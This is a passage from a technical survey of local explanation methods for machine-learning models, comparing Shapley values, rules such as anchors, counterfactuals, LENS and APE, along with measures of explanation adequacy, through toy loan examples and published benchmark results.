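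The rules and the minimal necessary sets determine each other. You can build a rule by taking at least one feature from every minimal necessary set and dropping any feature that isn't needed to cover them all. The first set contains only income, and the second contains savings and the guarantor, so the two rules are income with savings and income with the guarantor. Applying the same procedure to the rules gives the two necessary sets. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, credit this theorem to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, and trace the idea to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on fault diagnosis.

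The proof follows from the definitions:

1. Suppose a set *S* has no feature in common with some necessary set *N*. Changing features in *N* alone can change the prediction, and the changed input still has the original values on *S*. So *S* is not sufficient.
2. Suppose instead that *S* is not sufficient. Then some input matches the original on *S* but gets a different prediction. The features on which the two inputs differ form a necessary set that has nothing in common with *S*.
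3. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it overlaps every necessary set. It is enough to check the minimal ones, since every necessary set contains one. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that pass this check.
4. For the other direction, suppose *N* is not necessary. Then no change confined to *N* alters the prediction, so the remaining features are sufficient, and they contain a minimal sufficient set that misses *N*. So any set that overlaps every minimal sufficient set is necessary. Step 1 gives the converse, that a necessary set overlaps every sufficient set. The minimal necessary sets are therefore the minimal sets that overlap every minimal sufficient set.

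An exact rule and a counterfactual for the same prediction therefore always share at least one feature, and a feature that can flip the prediction by itself appears in every exact rule. Neither is guaranteed for an anchor with a precision of 0.95, because up to 5% of the inputs that satisfy the anchor get a different prediction. Each of those inputs is a counterfactual that breaks none of the anchor's conditions.

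### A common framework

Watson and colleagues include scores in the same framework by treating sufficiency as a probability. In the applicant's case, one table provides all three kinds of explanation.

| Features held fixed | Share of inputs that get a loan | Features free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | income, savings, guarantor |
| income | 3/4 | savings, guarantor |
| savings | 1/2 | income, guarantor |
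| guarantor | 1/2 | income, savings |
| savings, guarantor | 1/2 | income |
| income, savings | 1 | guarantor |
| income, guarantor | 1 | savings |
| all three | 1 | none |

The share in the middle column is the sufficiency of the fixed features, and a feature's Shapley value averages the differences the feature makes to that share. The rules are the smallest sets of fixed features with a share of 1. The counterfactuals change the smallest sets of free features in the rows with a share below 1. Scores and rules differ because a score combines differences from the whole table into one number, while a rule depends only on where the share reaches 1.

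The framework requires a model, a distribution of inputs over which to compute probabilities, a set of candidate conditions, and an order of preference among them, such as fewer conditions before more. LENS, the algorithm Watson and colleagues propose, goes through the candidates in order of preference. It estimates each one's sufficiency from samples, keeps those that reach a chosen threshold, and skips any candidate if it has already kept a preferable one. It then reports the joint necessity of the conditions it kept, which is the share of all cases with the given outcome that they cover together. Raising the threshold removes conditions, which tends to lower this share.

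In one experiment, Watson and colleagues tested whether the features with the highest SHAP scores are sufficient as a group. For 50 applicants from the German credit data and 25 emails from a spam dataset, they took the top *k* features by SHAP score, with *k* from 1 to 9, and compared each group's sufficiency with that of the best group of the same size found by LENS. The LENS groups were more sufficient at every size. LENS had an advantage because it chose its groups by the measure used in the comparison, but the result still shows that the highest-scoring features need not form the best group. In the film review, for example, the two highest-scoring words, "good" and "nice", produce only 0.7 together, while "good" and the low-scoring "very" produce the full 0.9.

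A second experiment compared LENS with the counterfactual library DiCE on 50 people from a census income dataset. LENS found less demanding changes for the vast majority of people, and DiCE found no minimal option that LENS had missed. The drawback is that LENS has many candidates to consider, since even ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets. Watson and colleagues therefore reduced each email to ten components, such as sender and subject, instead of treating every word as a feature.

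### The case against Shapley values

A second loan applicant has savings and a guarantor but no income. The toy lender refuses her and would do so with or without the savings or the guarantor, so the only minimal rule is "no income". Her Shapley values are −11/24 for income and +1/24 each for savings and the guarantor. Savings and the guarantor get nonzero scores even though neither affected the refusal.

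Marques-Silva and Huang regard such scores as misleading. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. By the duality theorem, using minimal necessary sets instead would pick out the same features. The revised version of their paper, published in *Communications of the ACM* as *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives the example of a college that predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 0 if they study humanities or sciences. If they study arts, it predicts 7 for those from urban households and 4 for the rest.

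The prediction to explain is the 1 for an honours student in sciences from an urban household. Her honours status guarantees it, and no other student gets a 1, so her subject and household are irrelevant. With all twelve combinations of features equally likely, the Shapley value of her honours status is calculated as follows:

| Already known | Average prediction | After adding honours status | Change | Weight |
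|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| urban household | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| both | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes sum to 0, so honours status, the decisive feature, scores 0. Her subject scores −1/2 and her household +1/12, although both are irrelevant. Now suppose the predictions for non-honours arts students change from 7 and 4 to 3 and 2, while those for honours students and science students stay the same. Honours status then scores 0.28 and ranks first, ahead of the subject at −0.22 and the household at 0.03.

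To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang computed exact Shapley values for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,544 predictions.

| What happens | Functions where it happens for at least one input | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
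| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The paper emphasises the middle column, which makes the problem look more common than the right-hand column does. Neither column shows how often the problem occurs in trained models, because most of these functions don't resemble anything a learning algorithm would produce. The table still shows that a non-zero score is very weak evidence that a feature mattered to a particular prediction.

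### Replies and repairs

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a mismatch between Shapley values and relevance is a defect even if they are different measures, because a score of zero for a decisive feature contradicts how earlier researchers justified the scores. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to model predictions in 2010, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of 0.

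The promise holds for the marginal version of SHAP if "no influence on the prediction" means that the model never uses the feature for any input, but it fails if the phrase means that the feature made no difference to this student or this applicant. The refused applicant's score of +1/24 for savings is correct in that the lender does favour savings on average. It is misleading only if she takes it to mean that her savings were a reason for her refusal or affected it. The critique therefore shows that a common reading of the scores is wrong, but not that the scores are wrong as averages.

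*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model on data that lie on a ring, where one feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point although the model depends on that feature. This is possible because computing SHAP values also involves querying the model off the ring. The paper also proves that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of the values that each feature takes in the data, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations. In the college example, honours status must therefore have a non-zero score for at least one other student. Conversely, if the model doesn't depend on a feature for any of those combinations, the feature's SHAP value is zero for all of them. The practical advice is to shuffle each column of the data independently before averaging the absolute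 scores, and only then to discard features with low averages.

Others trace the problem to the quantity that the Shapley formula divides up. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) point out in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the axioms behind the Shapley value cover how to combine the values of coalitions but not how to choose those values, and that no way of combining them can make up for a poor choice. The critics have come to a similar view, and Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* for keeping Shapley values under a new definition.

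Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) set out that definition in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A coalition is worth 1 if its features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The first loan applicant's scores become 4/6 for income and 1/6 each for savings and the guarantor. The second applicant's become 1 for income and 0 for the other two. Unlike the old scores, the new ones can't show that a feature counted against the prediction, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient coalition insufficient and so no score is negative.

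Létoffé and colleagues compared these scores with ordinary SHAP scores on ten tabular datasets and one set of handwritten digit images. They explained 50 predictions per tabular dataset and 20 for the images. Both methods used the same sampled inputs, so "sufficient" here means sufficient among those samples. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the top five features and gives the most weight to the first. They ranked the SHAP scores both by signed value and by absolute value, so some averages come in pairs.

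| Dataset | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Iris | 0.84 |
| Mux6 | 0.69 and 0.70 |
| Adult | 0.31 and 0.37 |
| Connect-4 | 0.19 and 0.21 |
| COIL | 0.05 and 0.08 |
| Digit images | 0.00 |

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two methods are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the smaller datasets. Random rankings of the four features in Iris would have an average overlap of about 0.41, and the maximum is 0.94, so an overlap of 0.84 is close agreement. For the 14 features of Adult, random rankings would average about 0.13. On COIL and the digit images, however, the features SHAP ranks highest are rarely the ones that contribute most to sufficiency.

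### When rules disagree with other rules

Choosing rules over scores can still leave more than one answer. The first loan applicant has two equally good rules, and the number can grow quickly. If a lender required any five of ten qualifications, an applicant with all ten would have 252 minimal rules, some pairs of which would share no features. Her ten Shapley values would be equal, which would reflect that the qualifications count equally but wouldn't show that five are enough.

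Some of the competing rules may be artefacts. Camburu and colleagues use a model that rates a beer's taste. "Tastes good, refreshing" has two genuine minimal subsets, because either adjective gives the same score when combined with "Tastes". "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing" also has two, but one pairs "Tastes" with the second "amazing", which describes the smell. That pair works only because deleting the words in between makes the adjective seem to describe the taste. In this case the Shapley values do distinguish the two occurrences, at 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

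Two rule methods can also disagree because they replace the words outside the rule differently. Watson and colleagues ran Anchors and LENS on a classifier of film reviews that had wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS returned "read", "forget" and "movie" as together sufficient for that label. Anchors returned a two-word rule, which the paper gives as "read" and "book" in one place and "read" and "movie" in another. Anchors replaced the other words at random, while LENS replaced them with "plate". LENS did not use the usual placeholder for an unknown word because that placeholder was enough to get a positive label.

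The gap was wider for "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", which the classifier correctly labelled negative. The anchor contained six of the seven words and had a precision of 0.95. LENS found that "choose" and "even" were each sufficient alone. It also found that replacing only "better" would flip the label. By the duality theorem, every strictly sufficient set must then contain "better", but neither one-word rule does. These results conflict because LENS tests "choose" by replacing all the other words at once, so it never tests the sentence with only "better" replaced. Anchors replaces random selections of words and can test such sentences, which probably explains why its rule is so much longer.

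## How is the adequacy of each kind of explanation measured?

Anchors and LENS found conflicting rules for the same film review because they tested candidate rules on different altered sentences. Measuring adequacy involves similar choices, such as which inputs to test on and what to put in place of a missing feature, so an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### What adequacy has meant

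The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed three main criteria for explication, the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one. In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) apply them to the information in an explanation. Similarity is the number of relevant aspects the information covers and the detail it gives about them. Exactness is its clarity, and fruitfulness is how useful it is for producing explanations. Sovrano and colleagues treat truth as a separate property, because an explanation can be clear and useful but wrong.

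Anyone choosing a method for a real model needs to consider whether its explanations are correct. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, call correctness the foundation of evaluation, because an explanation that need not be correct could be completely arbitrary. They reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations without human participants, and merged the proposals into 41 groups. Of these, 18 measure how well an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and three more do so in part. The rest measure properties such as length, the computation required and agreement with human expectations.

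Few of these measures come with a threshold for a good result. Most work has gone into influence scores, and 25 of the groups of measures apply to them. Researchers have used only 11 of the groups on surrogate models, the category that includes rule sets. Measures in the largest group, with 119 publications, compare explanations with an answer known in advance. If that answer comes from people marking what they consider important, a truthful explanation of a model that relies on something else will score badly.

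### Measures for influence scores

Adherence applies to scores that come from a surrogate *g*, as LIME's do. For a set *N* of inputs near the one being explained,

$$\text{adherence}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{z\in N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(z)=f(z)\bigr],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the surrogate and the model return the same class. The linear function fitted to the toy lender with equal weights is above 1/2 for the three inputs that lead to a loan. For an applicant with only an income, it is exactly 1/2. Its adherence is therefore 8/8 if a tie counts as a refusal and 7/8 if it counts as a loan.

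The choice of *N* can favour one method. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduces LEAF, a toolkit for evaluating linear explanations. LEAF draws *N* in the same way as LIME, and the paper notes that this could bias the measure towards LIME, because LIME fits its surrogate to a sample drawn that way. LEAF also checks the surrogate on the explained input alone, after reducing the explanation to the *K* features shown to the reader. This measure, local concordance, is max(0, 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)|). The loan applicant's three Shapley values and the baseline add up to her prediction of 1, which gives a concordance of 1. If she sees only the score for income, the total is 3/8 + 11/24 = 5/6, so the concordance is also 5/6.

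Deletion and retention tests ask whether the model's output depends on the features with high scores. With *v*(*S*) again the average output when only the features in *S* are fixed,

$$\text{deletion}(S)=f(x)-v(F\setminus S),\qquad \text{retention}(S)=f(x)-v(S).$$

Deleting important features should lower the output a lot, and keeping only those features should lower it little.

| Features in *S* | Sum of Shapley values | Fall when *S* is deleted | Fall when only *S* is kept |
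|---|---|---|---|
| income | 11/24 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| savings | 2/24 | 0 | 1/2 |
| savings, guarantor | 4/24 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| income, savings | 13/24 | 1/2 | 0 |

Removing income lowers the expected output from 1 to 1/2. Removing savings alone doesn't change the output, because the guarantor makes up for the missing savings, even though savings has a Shapley value of 2/24. Dembinsky and colleagues give this kind of redundancy as one reason deletion tests can mislead. The size of the fall also depends on what replaces the deleted feature. If the test sets income to 0 instead of averaging over both values, the output falls from 1 to 0.

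Some researchers summarise many deletions in one correlation. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) takes sets of features of a given size and correlates each set's total score with the change in output from altering it. For single features in the loan example, the falls in output are 1/2, 0 and 0 and the Shapley values are 11/24, 2/24 and 2/24, so the correlation is exactly 1. LIME's coefficients of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 also give a correlation of 1, as would any scores where income's is highest and the other two are equal. A perfect correlation therefore doesn't confirm the size of any score, or even that a feature with a non-zero score matters.

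A common measure of stability is the largest change in the explanation *e* relative to the change in the input, over the neighbours *x′* of *x*:

$$L=\max_{x'\in N}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

A lower *L* means a more stable explanation. Suppose the loan applicant loses her guarantor. She still gets the loan, but her Shapley values change from 11/24, 2/24 and 2/24 to 10/24, 7/24 and −2/24, which gives a ratio of about 0.27. The scores should change here, because her savings matter more without a guarantor. A method that returned the same scores for every input would have a perfect *L* of 0 but be useless. It is safer to require that a method give similar explanations when it is rerun on the same input. LEAF measures this by running a method repeatedly on one input and averaging the overlap between the selected sets of features. The overlap of two sets is the number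 of features they share divided by the number that appear in either.

The simplest measure of size is the number of features with non-zero scores. Cesarini and colleagues use the entropy −Σ*p* ln *p*, where *p* is a feature's share of the total absolute score. The applicant's shares are 11/15, 2/15 and 2/15, which gives 0.76. Three equal scores would give the maximum of 1.10, and a single non-zero score would give 0.

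In one example, LIME and SHAP each scored better on different LEAF measures. A random forest predicts from ten features whether someone often consumes caffeine, and each explanation shows four features. LIME's surrogate matched the model better in the neighbourhood (0.76 against 0.38 for SHAP), while SHAP had better local concordance (0.95 against 0.78). SHAP also chose the same four features in all 50 runs, but LIME did not. On three datasets with 15 or more features, SHAP's choices varied too, because its software does not evaluate every coalition of features when there are that many.

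LEAF's last measure, prescriptivity, tests how well an explanation shows what to change in the input to change the model's decision. It moves the input to the nearest point where the surrogate's output reaches the decision threshold, then checks how close the model's own output is to that threshold. In a favourable case, changing three features, including lowering systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, reduced a fictional patient's predicted heart risk from 0.81 to about 0.49. On the caffeine data, however, both LIME and SHAP scored poorly on this measure for nearest-neighbour models, neural networks and support vector machines with a curved boundary.

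### Measures for rules and counterfactuals

For a rule *A*, the basic measures are

$$\text{precision}(A)=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }A\bigr),\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=P\bigl(z\text{ satisfies }A\bigr),$$

together with length, the number of conditions in the rule. For a set of rules, one can also measure how much they overlap. The two loan rules both apply only to applicants with all three features, which is 1/8 of the inputs.

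Both probabilities depend on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose that, among applicants with an income, 90% had savings and 50% had a guarantor, independently of their savings. The rule "has an income" would then fail only for the 5% of them with neither. Its precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.95, enough to count as an anchor in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, even though the lender would still decide each application in the same way.

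To assess a counterfactual, one checks whether the model gives the altered input a different prediction, how far that input is from the original, and how many features differ. Removing the applicant's income changes the prediction and alters only one feature. Many counterfactual methods search directly for close inputs, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a quantity may no longer be a reliable test of a method's output if the method optimises it.

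### A common test for scores and rules

Precision and adherence are both shares of correct answers, but they are not comparable because adherence covers every input in the surrogate's neighbourhood, while precision covers only the inputs to which the rule applies. The samples also differ, since LIME, Anchors and LORE generate altered inputs differently. Other measures suit only one kind of explanation. A test that deletes features in order of importance needs a ranking, which a rule doesn't provide, and an entropy of 0.76 cannot be compared with a length of two conditions. The stability ratio has a similar problem because its value depends on how the rule is turned into numbers. For example, when the applicant loses her guarantor, all three scores change but the rule "income and savings" still applies.

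The closest thing to a common test is to use each explanation to predict the model's output on the same inputs, and to count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. No method should have used these inputs to build its explanation. A rule abstains when an input doesn't satisfy its conditions. A set of Shapley values describes a single input, so it must be turned into a function before it can make predictions for others. LEAF divides each Shapley value by the difference between the feature's value and the feature's average to get a slope. For the applicant, the slopes are 11/12, 1/6 and 1/6, and the resulting function is wrong in one case, giving 2/3 for the person with only an income.

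The toy lender has only eight possible inputs, so none of them is fresh, but they show how the counting works:

| Explanation | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's linear function (a tie counts as a refusal) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values as a linear function | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule "income and savings" | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Both loan rules | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| "Income and savings", otherwise refusal | 7 | 1 | 0 |

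The single rule scores 2/2 if abstentions are ignored and 2/8 if they count as errors. Adding "otherwise refusal" raises the score to 7/8, but that default isn't part of the rule. Which score matters depends on the user. An auditor who wants to anticipate all of the lender's decisions needs a rule that rarely abstains. An applicant advising a friend who also has an income and savings only needs the rule to be reliable in that case.

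### Direct comparisons on tabular data

Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (2022), came close to such a test. They explained 50 test cases for each of nine models: a logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees on each of three datasets. The methods were LIME, SHAP, DALEX (another method that produces scores), Anchors and LORE. This is their adherence, averaged over the three models for each dataset:

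| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DALEX | Anchors | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| German credit | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| COMPAS, three classes | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

Naretto and colleagues conclude that the rule-based methods perform best, but these figures don't support that. LIME equals or beats LORE for eight of the nine models, and Anchors does worse than SHAP on two of the three datasets. The test also favours methods with a surrogate, because Naretto and colleagues scored each surrogate on the same inputs they had used to train it. For methods without a surrogate, they built a very simple model from the explanation, so SHAP's low figures may partly reflect that conversion.

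Their second argument for rules is stability, measured by the ratio *L* above. They treat a higher *L* as better, but it means that similar inputs get explanations that differ more. On German credit, the averages of *L* were between 622 and 757 for LORE, between 101 and 124 for Anchors, and below 39 for the three score methods. These figures therefore count against the rules, but they don't prove that rules are less stable, because a vector that encodes a rule and a vector of scores are on different scales.

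For the three score methods, Naretto and colleagues also correlated the scores with the effect of removing each feature. SHAP had the highest correlation for eight of the nine models. Its correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.57 overall, compared with 0.03 to 0.34 for LIME. So the method whose surrogate best imitated the model was often worse at identifying the features whose removal had a large effect.

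### Direct comparisons on text

Cesarini and colleagues compared scores and rules on 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and report that scores have higher fidelity. In the part of their experiment closest to a common test, global surrogates predicted the classifier's label for every review. With 10,000 words as features, a logistic regression matched the classifier on 99% of reviews and a decision tree on 76%. With only the ten most common words, the figures were 100% and 88%. But the classifier was a linear support vector machine, which bases each decision on a weighted sum of words. A linear surrogate can copy such a model almost exactly, while a tree has to approximate the sum with a series of yes-or-no splits. Rules might well have had higher fidelity than scores if the classifier itself had been built from rules.

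Cesarini and colleagues used different measures for the two kinds of local explanation, influence scores and rules, so the results for one can't be compared with those for the other. With 10,000 words, LIME's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the effect of altering the words. Anchors scored 0.65 on a measure of how often a rule predicts correctly, and its rules covered 7% of the reviews on average. Both methods' results also depend on the number of words. With only the ten most common words, LIME's correlation was −0.02, and Anchors scored 0.54 for correctness with 32% coverage. SHAP ran out of memory at 10,000 words, so it can't be used at that size.

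They also asked 42 people to label reviews as positive or negative, with and without an explanation as a hint. Rules shortened response times more than scores did, and anchors helped the most. But when 39 participants chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 chose the logistic regression, 9 the decision tree, 2 LIME and 1 Anchors. This may partly reflect a preference for global explanations, which tend to contain words obviously related to films. Participants also judged the reviews rather than predicting what the classifier would do, so faster answers don't show that they understood the model better.

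### Tests on models whose workings are known

With a transparent model, one can check an explanation against what the model actually computes. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that add up separate functions, each of one or more features:

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where *D*ⱼ is the set of features used by the *j*-th function. The value of each function is its true contribution to the output. If a function combines several features, there is no single correct way to divide its contribution among them. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up the explainer's scores for those features and compare the total with the function's value.

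Some earlier tests took the coefficients of a linear regression as the true scores. Carmichael and Scheirer object that LIME and SHAP don't report contributions in that form. If a linear model multiplies income by *w* and the features are independent, the SHAP score for income is *w* times the difference between this person's income and the average. Someone with an average income gets a score of 0 however large *w* is, and a test based on coefficients would wrongly count that as an error. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, also point out that tests that compare only the order and signs of the scores can't distinguish a model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 from one with 0.5 and 0.3.

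Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explainers on 2,000 synthetic models and on additive models trained on real data. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the explained and true contributions are in the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated. On three real tabular datasets, SHAP's average error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. SHAP also did best on the synthetic models, but every explainer became less accurate as interactions between features became more numerous or involved more features.

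The test suits SHAP particularly well. In an additive model, the exact marginal Shapley values of the features in one function add up to that function's value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, so exact Shapley values would have no error, and the errors they found for SHAP probably come from approximation. Their results show that SHAP's software computes these contributions well and that LIME's coefficients are a poor substitute for them, but not that SHAP is better for finding the effect of a small change near the input.

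Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the explainers that best reproduced the model's output gave the most accurate contributions. The rank correlation between these two measures ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across seven combinations of dataset and model, so high adherence to the model's output doesn't guarantee accurate contributions.

Rules lack a comparable test. Dembinsky and colleagues found no measure that compares a surrogate with a known correct one, and suggest this is because several equivalent surrogates may exist. For the loan applicant, a test that accepted only the rule "income and savings" would wrongly reject "income and guarantor".

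### The problem of unrealistic inputs

Deletion tests, like LIME and KernelSHAP, query the model on artificial inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model's output for these inputs may reveal nothing about how it treats real applicants. Adherence has the same weakness when the neighbourhood is synthetic, as *To trust or not to trust an explanation* acknowledges.

A dishonest lender could exploit this. Rawal and colleagues recreated a known attack in which a model uses race or gender to decide on realistic inputs but switches to a harmless feature, the foil, for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explainer then ranks the foil as the most important feature, and a deletion test may support that false explanation.

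Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE, which uses only real data. For each case, it does the following:

1. It takes the *n* features with the largest absolute scores in the explanation.
2. It finds the *k* cases in the dataset that are closest to this one on those features alone.
3. It predicts the model's output for this case from the model's outputs for those neighbours.

AXE is the share of cases in which this prediction is correct. For the toy lender with *n* = 1 and a large dataset in which all eight inputs are equally common, explanations that always rank income first would score 7/8, because the prediction would be wrong only for applicants who have an income and nothing else. Explanations that always rank savings first would score 5/8.

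Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten deceptive models built from three datasets, which cover lending, criminal justice and crime in US communities. They wrote the competing explanations by hand, naming the protected feature as most important in some and a foil in others. AXE gave the truthful explanations the higher score for all ten models. A test that changes the most important feature and measures the effect on the output failed for three models, and one that changes the least important feature failed for seven. For one model trained on German credit data, AXE scored the truthful explanation at 1.00 and the false one at 0.68, while the test that changes the most important feature scored them at 0.03 and 0.15.

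The deceptive models were an easy case for AXE in one respect, because each relied on a single feature for real inputs. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. Janzing and colleagues' model uses only one of two inputs that are always equal, so an explanation that named the unused input would get a perfect AXE score, since that input predicts the output perfectly. A deletion test would expose the mistake, but only by creating an input in which the two values differ, which never happens in the data. With strongly correlated features, one therefore has to choose between a test that can't separate them and one that runs the model on cases it was never trained for.

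AXE also uses only the set of top features, ignoring the sign and size of their scores. One could therefore apply it to the features named in a rule and compare rules with scores on real data, although Rawal and colleagues tested it only on scores. The comparison would need the same number of features from the rule and the scores, and it would leave out the thresholds in the rule's conditions, which are often what the recipient most wants to know.

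## How can one test whether a linear explanation fits, or a rule is needed?

Adherence, precision and AXE all score an explanation after a method has produced it. *When Should We Use Linear Explanations?* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2022) proposes a test to run before generating one. The test examines the model near the input and recommends either a linear explanation or a rule, the two forms that, according to Sarpong and Commey, span the range of local surrogate designs. It is part of a method called Adapted Post-hoc Explanations (APE), which Delaunay extended from tabular data to text in his thesis.

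A linear surrogate separates the classes near the input with one straight cut, and its coefficients give the direction of the cut. If the other class lies on several sides of the input, different cuts may imitate the model about equally well but rank the features differently. Delaunay and colleagues call a linear explanation suitable only if no two surrogates with different rankings share the highest adherence in the neighbourhood. APE checks this by examining how the two classes are arranged around the nearest part of the decision boundary, not by comparing surrogates.

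### How APE decides

For tabular data, the procedure is as follows:

1. APE finds the closest counterfactual. Its search algorithm, Growing Fields, draws 2,000 altered inputs at a time from a region around the original. It halves the region until none of them gets a different prediction, then enlarges it by a factor of 1.8 at a time until one does. Distances allow for each feature's spread in the data, so that €30 of salary counts for far less than 30 years of age.
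2. It draws a new sample from a region centred on the counterfactual and wide enough to reach the original input. This sample straddles the boundary, whereas one centred on the input might contain a single class.
3. It tests whether the sampled inputs of each class form one cluster. The test folds the cloud of points around a pivot. If there are two clusters, folding brings them together, and the spread falls much more than it would for one cluster.
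4. It tests whether the two classes can be separated, using Thornton's index.
5. If the sample passes both tests, APE fits a linear surrogate, widens the region for as long as adherence does not fall, and returns the surrogate's scores with the closest counterfactual. Otherwise it returns a rule, together with one counterfactual for each cluster of the opposite class. The rule comes from Anchors or from a decision tree at most three levels deep.

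Thornton's index is the share of points whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class:

$$s(X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{z\in X}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(\Gamma_X(z))=f(z)\bigr],$$

where Γ*ₓ*(*z*) is the point in *X* closest to *z*, other than *z* itself. *X* contains equal numbers of sampled points from the input's class and from outside it, plus any training examples that fall in the region. APE requires an index of exactly 1.

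The index is a shortcut, because exact tests of linear separability take at least as much computation as fitting the surrogate. It can be wrong in both directions. Suppose four applicants differ only in income, with values of 0, 2, 3 and 5, and the model refuses the first two and accepts the others. A cut at 2.5 separates them perfectly, but the applicants at 2 and 3 are each other's nearest neighbours, so the index is only 1/2. Such pairs become more likely as the sample gets denser near the boundary, so the result depends partly on the sample size. Now suppose the model accepts applicants at 0, 1, 20 and 21 and refuses those at 10 and 11. The index is 1, although no single cut works. The cluster test is meant to catch this case, since the accepted applicants form two groups.

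### Two examples

Moons is a synthetic dataset with two numerical features and two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. Delaunay explains a prediction for the input (0.05, 0.29). The input's counterfactuals form three clusters, centred at (−0.91, 0.25) to its left, (0.01, 0.76) above it and (0.96, 0.19) to its right. A linear surrogate fitted at the left cluster gives the first feature a score of 0.79, and one fitted at the right cluster gives it −0.53.

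Each score is correct at its own boundary, since raising the first feature leads towards the input's class at the left-hand boundary and away from it at the right-hand one. Averaging the scores gives 0.13, which would make the feature seem almost unimportant, even though a large enough change in either direction alters the prediction. A rule can capture both effects by setting a lower and an upper limit on the feature.

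The second example uses a neural network that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The first passenger is a 42-year-old woman in first class, travelling with three children, and the network predicts that she survived. APE selects a linear explanation, with weights of 0.5 for sex and 0.2 each for class and children. The closest counterfactual changes only her sex.

The second passenger is a 25-year-old man in second class with one sibling and no children aboard, and the network predicts that he died. This time APE rejects a linear explanation and returns the rule "male and no children", with three counterfactuals: a woman, a man with two children, and a woman with one child. Changing either his sex or the number of children alone is enough to flip the prediction, so by the duality theorem every exact rule must include both features, as this one does. The third counterfactual changes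 more than it needs to because APE reports the centre of each cluster rather than the smallest change in it. The man's case seems to be rare, since in the main evaluation APE accepted a linear explanation for all 100 Titanic passengers tested with this kind of network.

### Does approval predict a better linear explanation?

The main evaluation used 12 tabular datasets, six real and six synthetic, and five classifiers: gradient-boosted trees, a neural network, a random forest, a support vector machine and a voting ensemble of three models. For each of the 60 combinations, Delaunay fitted linear surrogates to 100 predictions, whether or not the test approved them. He then compared adherence between the approved and rejected cases. The table gives the range across the five classifiers for some of the datasets.

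| Dataset | Share rejected | Adherence where approved | Adherence where rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 0–9% | 0.95–0.96 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Titanic | 0–16% | 0.72–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Cancer | 0–21% | 0.41–0.51 | 0.38–0.50 |
| Adult | 25–65% | 0.33–0.68 | 0.30–0.64 |
| Moons | 42–85% | 0.92 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Cat Blobs | 48–86% | 0.87–0.97 | 0.79–0.96 |
| Diabetes | 88–98% | 0.63–0.80 | 0.26–0.59 |
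| Mortality | 100% | none approved | 0.42–1.00 |

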